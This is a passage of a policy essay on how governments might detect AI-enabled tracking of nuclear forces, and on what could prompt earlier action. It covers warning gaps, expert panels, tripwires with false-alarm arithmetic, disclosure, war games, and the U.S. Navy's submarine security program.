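Rivals would probably be most likely to discover such an advance in software through a leak, but automation would make leaks less likely. If each person who knows about a program has a one in 5,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, and 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one leak within five years is about 63 percent. If AI does most of the work and only 100 people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. A leak to a foreign intelligence service might also stay secret, as John Walker's did for nearly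 18 years, and so alert a few officials without creating public pressure. Leaked claims about software would also be hard to check, because rivals could not examine software in photographs as they can a silo.

Tests would reveal less about the software than about the hardware. Other countries can watch an interceptor fly, but they would already know that the interceptors existed. Tracking software needs no special test, because its owner can follow a rival's launchers during exercises and later check the results against better images. The objection that nobody could test a disarming strike is therefore stronger for the attack as a whole than for the search that comes before it.

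A submarine crew might discover that something was following it. Soviet captains used to lead suspected pursuers past friendly ships and sensors that could detect them, and China and Russia, which keep their missile submarines near home, could do the same with drones. A captured drone would be solid evidence, and pictures of it could provide the image that a focusing event usually needs. If the attacker depends on drones that trail submarines for months, rivals have a fair chance of catching one in time to respond. But the navy that caught it might prefer to study it in secret, and a crew would find nothing if its submarine were tracked only from orbit or by distant sensors.

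A government that wanted concessions would have to reveal its capability. Pimpale thinks a country with a clear lead might do so openly, hoping its rival would give way without a fight. This is quite likely if coercion is the aim, but the threat would come in the middle of a crisis, too late for the rival to dig tunnels or build more submarines. The rival could still send out its existing submarines and launchers and get ready to fire on warning. It also could not easily tell a real threat from a bluff.

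The event most likely to come early enough is an attack on some other country's forces. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit strategic bombers at their bases, and Israel struck Iran's missile forces before they could retaliate in strength. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that these attacks show the danger to mobile nuclear forces, especially China's. Both attacks were public and produced pictures, but their lesson for AI is indirect because the bombers were parked in the open at known airfields and Iran's air defenses were much weaker than China's. A government that studied only these cases might spend its money on guarding bases and leave its launchers exposed to satellites.

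### Fear of an ability that may not exist

Rivals may also react too soon or too strongly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), some Chinese strategists already feared that the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces in a first strike. Pimpale quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer who said that same year that the navy could not be sure of finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis, even though they were fairly noisy. If the officer was right, the United States lacked the ability those strategists feared, at least at sea.

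Responding to such fears creates dangers whether or not the fears are justified. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned that China would need large numbers of ordinary warships and aircraft to protect its missile submarines, and that its neighbors could see this as an attempt to dominate the region. Missile launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior commanders decide when to fire. Pimpale expects rivals to consider attacking each other's satellites and AI supply chains before any of the megaprojects is finished.

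Chinese surveillance raises a similar worry for American forces. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether the mobile missile launchers that the U.S. Army and Marine Corps are bringing to the Pacific would survive. Each country can see the other's satellites but has to guess at the software that analyzes their data.

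Rivals who can see a buildup's hardware but not how well it performs are more likely to assume the worst. Stein and colleagues judge that space-based interceptors would be expensive and easy to get around, yet would still provoke dangerous responses, because a Russian or Chinese planner could not safely assume that they would fail. In the launcher example, a cautious planner who knew only the satellites' orbits would assume a sighting on every pass, and so would prepare from the first day for a search area of about 110 square kilometers, when the software could at that point narrow it only to 11,300 square kilometers.

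## What could take the place of a focusing event

A government that can't inspect a rival's tracking software can still find out how easy its own forces are to track. The U.S. Navy has run a program to do this for its missile submarines since 1969. Regular reviews like this one have the best record of the possible substitutes for a focusing event. Expert panels, tripwires, disclosure and war games can also make a government act sooner, but each can push it toward the wrong response.

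### Why warnings go unanswered

Conflict scholars use the term "warning-response gap" for policymakers' tendency to ignore early warnings. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades three parts of the warning process separately: whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether their warning reached people who could act, and whether those people took it seriously. There are five grades, from full success to complete failure. The table shows Ikani's grades for three cases, based on 23 public records.

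| Warning | Analysis | Delivery | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 election, United States | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russian annexation of Crimea in 2014, European Union | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, the FBI's telephone warning failed to prompt a quick response. By the summer of 2015 the FBI knew that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. An agent called the committee's switchboard in September, and the operator transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was really from the FBI. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails.

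In the European case, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden warned about Russia in the right forum, the EU's council of foreign ministers. Their colleagues discounted the warnings because both men were known as hawks who had raised the alarm before. Several governments also had close energy ties to Russia. Better intelligence would have done little to fix either problem.

Ikani's scheme grades how leaders receive a warning, so a government can get the top grade by considering the warning and then doing very little. This limit matters for slow threats. Governments often do little because they worry about the harm that acting could cause. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders had been warned, but they feared that mobilizing would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

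Uncertainty about AI makes delay easier to defend. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it may have created a period of "false stability," in which expensive precautions look premature as long as scientists disagree about whether AI will soon undermine existing defenses.

More warnings would not necessarily help. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, argues that they could first lead governments into costly overreactions, then paralyze them once there were more warnings than they could act on. Based on six pilot cases, Meyer suggests that overreaction and underreaction share three causes: institutions learn the wrong lessons from earlier incidents, separate offices each watch for one kind of threat, and officials already want a particular outcome.

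Swine flu and COVID-19 illustrate the first cause. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly judged how far swine flu would spread but was slow to say that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted. British planners then relied too heavily on their experience of 2009. They rated the possible impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of a new infectious disease at three, and when COVID-19 arrived, their plan was for influenza. Meyer's cases are too few to prove the argument, but they suggest that efforts to reduce complacency should also address the causes of panic.

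### Panels with access to leaders

An expert panel can give analysts a more direct route to leaders. The best-known success is the Killian panel of 1955, whose chairman could see President Eisenhower in his office. A less famous panel probably did more for the survivability of American forces. In the late 1960s, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied whether missile submarines could survive a Soviet attack. Rozmus, an analyst who helped set up the navy's submarine security program, writes in *SSBN Security* that the task force concluded the country lacked the data and models to tell. Although the task force had found no Soviet breakthrough, its conclusion helped persuade the Pentagon to fund two decades or more of research.

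AI needs panels of this kind because officials and researchers often know different things. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. By that definition, a technology can surprise a government long after specialists have understood it. DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the Chinese papers. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between the two groups.

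Their framework follows a technology through its whole life. The surprise may lie in a scientific breakthrough, its timing, an unexpected use, how fast the technology spreads, its long-term side effects, or its combination with other technologies. A panel that watched only for breakthroughs would miss better tracking software, which would mostly belong to the last group because its military value would come from satellites and drones that rivals already knew about.

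Panels are easy to capture. Critics of détente pressed for the Team B exercise of 1976, and most of its specific corrections made the official estimate worse. A panel on AI and nuclear forces would need people from AI companies, and those companies would gain from contracts if the panel warned of a serious threat. The risk of capture would be lower if several authorities appointed the members and everyone cleared to read the report could see their disagreements.

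Langan Riekhof and Lin propose a permanent "policy devil's advocate" who would press decision-makers to prepare for events that seem unlikely. They offer no evidence that such an office changes decisions. Israeli intelligence has had a contrarian unit for decades, and Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023.

A panel's influence also depends on a leader who wants to hear from it. *No End to National Security Surprises* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2024), by a former U.S. National Intelligence Council official, describes every administration since the Second World War as preoccupied with immediate demands. It says Eisenhower's was arguably the last to build strategic planning into its national security decisions.

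### Tripwires and false alarms

A tripwire is a measurable condition, set in advance, that obliges a government to decide or act when it is met, whether or not anyone is alarmed. American law has contained one for weapons costs since the 1980s. If a major program's unit cost rises 25 percent above its current baseline, the Pentagon must cancel it unless the secretary of defense certifies to Congress that it is essential. In 2024 the Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman, exceeded that threshold. The law forced the Pentagon to review the program but left the outcome to its judgment. The Pentagon put the cost 81 percent above the 2020 estimate, ordered a restructuring and kept the program.

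In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) want Australia's cabinet to agree in advance who may act when a crisis, such as economic coercion or a serious cyberattack, passes certain thresholds, and to rehearse the arrangement. Their main concern is "integration lag", when events move faster than a government can combine its information and decide. They also recommend that warning systems track how pressures build up and interact, because a simple yes-or-no threshold can miss this. A scale with several levels, each tied to a modest step, would meet both aims. It would also be harder for a rival to evade than a single threshold, which the rival could stay just below.

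False alarms are a more basic difficulty. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a real breakout, in which a rival becomes able to carry out a disarming strike. Suppose also that an indicator detects 80 percent of breakouts but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of ordinary years. Over 1,000 years, the indicator would detect 16 of 20 breakouts and give 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, would be real.

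| Indicator | Chance that an alarm is real | Breakouts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% false-alarm rate | 14% | 20% |
| 5% false-alarm rate | 25% | 20% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 62% | 20% |
| Two independent indicators with 10% false-alarm rates, both required | 57% | 36% |

Requiring a second indicator makes an alarm four times as believable, but the government then misses more than a third of breakouts. The 57 percent figure also assumes that the indicators err independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same satellites or informants.

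A 14 percent chance of a breakout is still seven times the usual 2 percent, so the government should do something. A hedge is worthwhile if it costs less than 14 percent of the loss it would prevent in a real breakout. Sending another submarine to sea, moving launchers at irregular times and setting out decoys would each cost far less than that, and the government can reverse all three if the alarm proves false.

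Putting missiles on a higher launch alert is different because it can itself cause a nuclear war. Suppose a rival with a real breakout would attack in one year out of 100. After an alarm, the chance of attack within the year would then be about one in 700 (14 percent of 1 percent). If the higher alert raised the chance of war by mistake by more than that, it would do more harm than good, even if it was certain to deter the attack.

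Nobody can measure these risks precisely, but the record of alerts is not reassuring. Rozmus recalls that raising readiness in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 set off actions throughout the American commands that looked like preparations for a first strike. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, decided on its own to begin flying the opening missions of its war plan as a signal to Moscow. The United States raised its nuclear alert again during the Yom Kippur War, and officials who ordered it later admitted that it was probably unnecessary.

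The navy also once equipped submarine crews with a receiver to detect the electromagnetic pulses of nuclear explosions, so they could fire their missiles between bursts. According to Rozmus, the receiver picked up lightning and confirmed that about 1,100 thunderstorms are in progress on earth at any time.

### Disclosure by spies and outsiders

Disclosure can make a secret trend public. In the most successful recent case, researchers outside government found China's missile silo fields in commercial satellite images. Outside analysts are much less likely to find an improvement in software, and intelligence services that learn of one may be unable to prove it without losing the source.

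The 2016 election shows how strong that constraint is. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of one of the Russian hacking groups, and into a security camera in its corridor, and had told the Americans. Publishing evidence from this access could have ended it. In July 2016 the director of national intelligence was still saying publicly that the government was unsure who was behind the attacks.

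The effect of a disclosure also depends on the reputation of whoever makes it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies warned of the attack in great detail, and the Biden administration accepted the warning. France and Germany were not convinced, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

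Governments may also disclose information to mislead rivals. In *Selective Disclosure*, a monograph from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Mahnken (2020) proposes that the United States reveal or hint at capabilities to make rivals waste money. The hints could concern technological dead ends or a fictitious breakthrough in finding hidden forces. One suggested aim is to make rivals worry about their nuclear deterrent so that they spend less on conventional forces.

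This might work, and a rival that responded by hiding its missiles better would be no more dangerous than before. But it could just as well build more warheads or prepare to launch on warning. Mahnken acknowledges that Americans understand China and Russia less well today than they understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War, so they are poorly placed to frighten either country about its nuclear weapons. The policy would also make honest disclosures less useful, since any announcement about tracking submarines might be a bluff.

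Green and Long's theory implies that states will rarely reveal the advantages a rival could most easily counter. Independent analysts could provide some of the missing information by using commercial images and freely available software to look for mobile launchers, then publishing how many they found. This would give governments a minimum estimate of what a rival could do. Publishing the locations and methods would also help others find the launchers, so the analysts would do better to publish the success rate and withhold the rest.

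### Games and demonstrations

An expert interviewed by Pruet and colleagues for their OpenAI paper said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." The paper's acknowledgments name 18 people consulted, most of them current or former national security officials or heads of research laboratories. The remark was about whether armed forces would adopt AI, not about the safety of nuclear forces, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in that adoption. But the remark fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders trust vivid, personal information over statistics. The OpenAI paper proposes letting decision-makers try the technology themselves in a safe setting.

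The strongest evidence that an exercise can take the place of a focusing event comes from computer security. In 1997, a National Security Agency team broke into Pentagon networks with publicly available tools in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. At the end of 1998, the Pentagon set up its first joint unit to defend its networks. The exercise doesn't fully explain that decision, because real intruders, two of them California teenagers, had broken into military computers that February. Officials who had seen the exercise at least had reason to take the intrusion seriously.

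Britain's Exercise Cygnus shows how a good exercise can have little effect. In 2016 officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. They also found that government bodies shared information poorly, and Ikani notes that the same weakness undermined decisions in 2020. Because the exercise prepared officials for influenza, a government that had applied every lesson would still have been only partly ready for COVID-19.

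The people who design a game decide much of what its players learn. They can make a rival's software as good as they like, and so create urgency without evidence. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that red teams, which play the adversary, fail when they know too little about its culture and thinking and end up playing themselves. Coyne and colleagues argue that all major national security exercises should include several emergencies at once, because governments often fail to coordinate when problems overlap.

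A test on real forces leaves less room for invention. A defense ministry could ask its analysts to find its own launchers or submarines during a routine exercise, using only sensors and software that a rival could plausibly have. The minister would see a map with, say, six of 20 launchers correctly marked, along with every truck the software had mistaken for one. The map would be vivid, and it would not be exaggerated if the analysts also reported their failures. It would have to stay secret, because a rival could learn from it which launchers to look for and how.

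Coyne and colleagues, most of whom have worked in Australian intelligence, ask how a government can find the will to reform without a crisis. They propose creating that will through exercises, independent audits, budget incentives and the performance agreements of senior officials. They also want a classified annual assessment of how quickly departments make joint decisions and recover from disruption. These recommendations have no track record yet. Still, an official whose promotion depends on fixing a weakness will have a reason to fix it even after any exercise has been forgotten.

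### Reviews that need no alarm

The navy's submarine security program grew out of a gradual threat. In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, cited the growing number and quality of Soviet submarines and proposed a separate budget line for the survivability of American ones. Holmboe and Seymour reproduce his reasoning in *APL's Submarine Security Program*. He feared that if the same people worked on both hunting and hiding submarines, one task would crowd out the other. The Pentagon therefore gave the work to the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University, which was not responsible for hunting Soviet submarines.

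The laboratory's instructions were to be guided by what the laws of physics permit, and not by what intelligence had observed. It did not need a spy to report that the Soviet Union was working on a detection method before it studied that method. For each way of detecting a submarine, the work went roughly as follows:

1. Analysts asked whether the method could threaten one submarine or the whole fleet.
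2. They listed what they did not know, such as how much a sonar could gain from better processing in a changeable ocean.
3. They ran experiments to find out, usually at sea with real submarines.
4. If the method could not work, they recorded the result and stopped.
5. If it could, the navy changed its tactics or equipment, or collected more intelligence.

According to Rozmus, the program found weaknesses in specific tones in the submarines' noise, in how crews exposed periscopes and masts, and in substances left in the wake. The navy developed a countermeasure for each. Some fixes cost almost nothing. In 1968, for example, as the program was starting, the navy reversed two priorities in its Atlantic Fleet orders, which had ranked continuous radio reception first and staying undetected third.

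The program is also cheap. The U.S. Navy's *SSBN Security Tech Program* (2018) puts its budget at $32.9 million for fiscal 2017, and HigherGov's *SSBN Security Technology Program* lists a request of $63.3 million for fiscal 2026. Congress provided $25 billion for missile defense in July 2025, almost 400 times the 2026 request.

The main witnesses all worked in the program, and nobody can say how much of the submarines' safety was due to the program's research and how much to Soviet weakness. Their accounts are more credible because they include the program's failures. For years its analysts assumed that war would begin with a surprise attack and a single massive response. In 1985–86, when they considered a long conventional war, they found potentially serious weaknesses they had missed. They also overlooked the Walker spy ring. Rozmus blames a lack of "wisdom, courage or humility". The analysts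 were studying the physics of detection, so they had no particular reason to consider what a spy could give away.

Finding a weakness is also easier than paying to remove it. The navy did not set up a companion program to build countermeasures until 1985, about sixteen years after the research began. Research on hiding submarines also helps people who hunt them. Holmboe and Seymour list new antisubmarine plans among the possible results of a positive finding, and in the 1980s the laboratory began supporting American programs to track other countries' submarines. A survivability review can therefore add to the counterforce capabilities that alarm a rival.

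The same method suits software well. A country's engineers could build the best tracking program they can and test it on their own forces every year, so the country would not need to know how good a rival's program is. They could report how long each launcher stayed in view, how well the decoys worked and which fixes would help most. The results would also make a better tripwire than satellite counts. For example, if the engineers could follow more than a fifth of the launchers for an hour, the defense minister would have 90 days to fund a remedy or explain in writing why not.

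Such reviews would lean toward pessimism. Rear Admiral Robert Wertheim, who managed the program in the 1970s, said that "in the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat", and a laboratory whose budget depends on threats has an incentive to produce many theories. The best protection is to close questions regularly, as in the fourth step above, and outside reviewers should check that this happens.

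### Would they work in China and Russia?

Survivability reviews would probably transfer best, because they don't require a free press or a worried legislature. In 1964, Moscow ordered the long-range missile that would make its submarines safer, before it had good evidence of how closely the Americans would track them. Both countries have engineers who could use AI to test their own forces. The likely weakness is that bad news may not reach leaders or crews. In 1978, USS *Batfish* followed a Soviet submarine whose captain kept to a timetable, even though Moscow had been reading American submarine secrets for a decade.

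Panels look less promising in China, where Xi Jinping seems to have decided on the nuclear buildup without his own senior specialists. Specialists who contradict a leader in such a system risk punishment, so a panel may tell him what he already believes. Even so, a leader who demands foresight can get some. The *Jerusalem Strategic Tribune* article cites Singapore, where one party has governed since independence and successive prime ministers have insisted on long-range planning.

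Public disclosure would put little direct pressure on the Chinese or Russian government, since neither faces a legislature that could act on it. Their specialists do read American budget documents and journals, so both governments still learn from disclosures in the United States. Outsiders know little about how far Chinese and Russian leaders take part in war games or what they learn from them.

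Tripwires are the most worrying to export. In both countries, the quickest and cheapest response to an alarm is to get ready to fire sooner, and a 14 percent chance of a real breakout justifies that step less than any other. A government is more likely to choose a safer response if decoys, tunnels and spare communications are already in place.

The timing of hedges also affects how other countries interpret them. If China sent out most of its launchers a day after a secret indicator tripped, American analysts would see what looked like preparations for war and might recommend raising the alert level of their own forces. China could get the same protection by keeping some launchers always on the move, with decoys among them, and Washington would have much less to react to.
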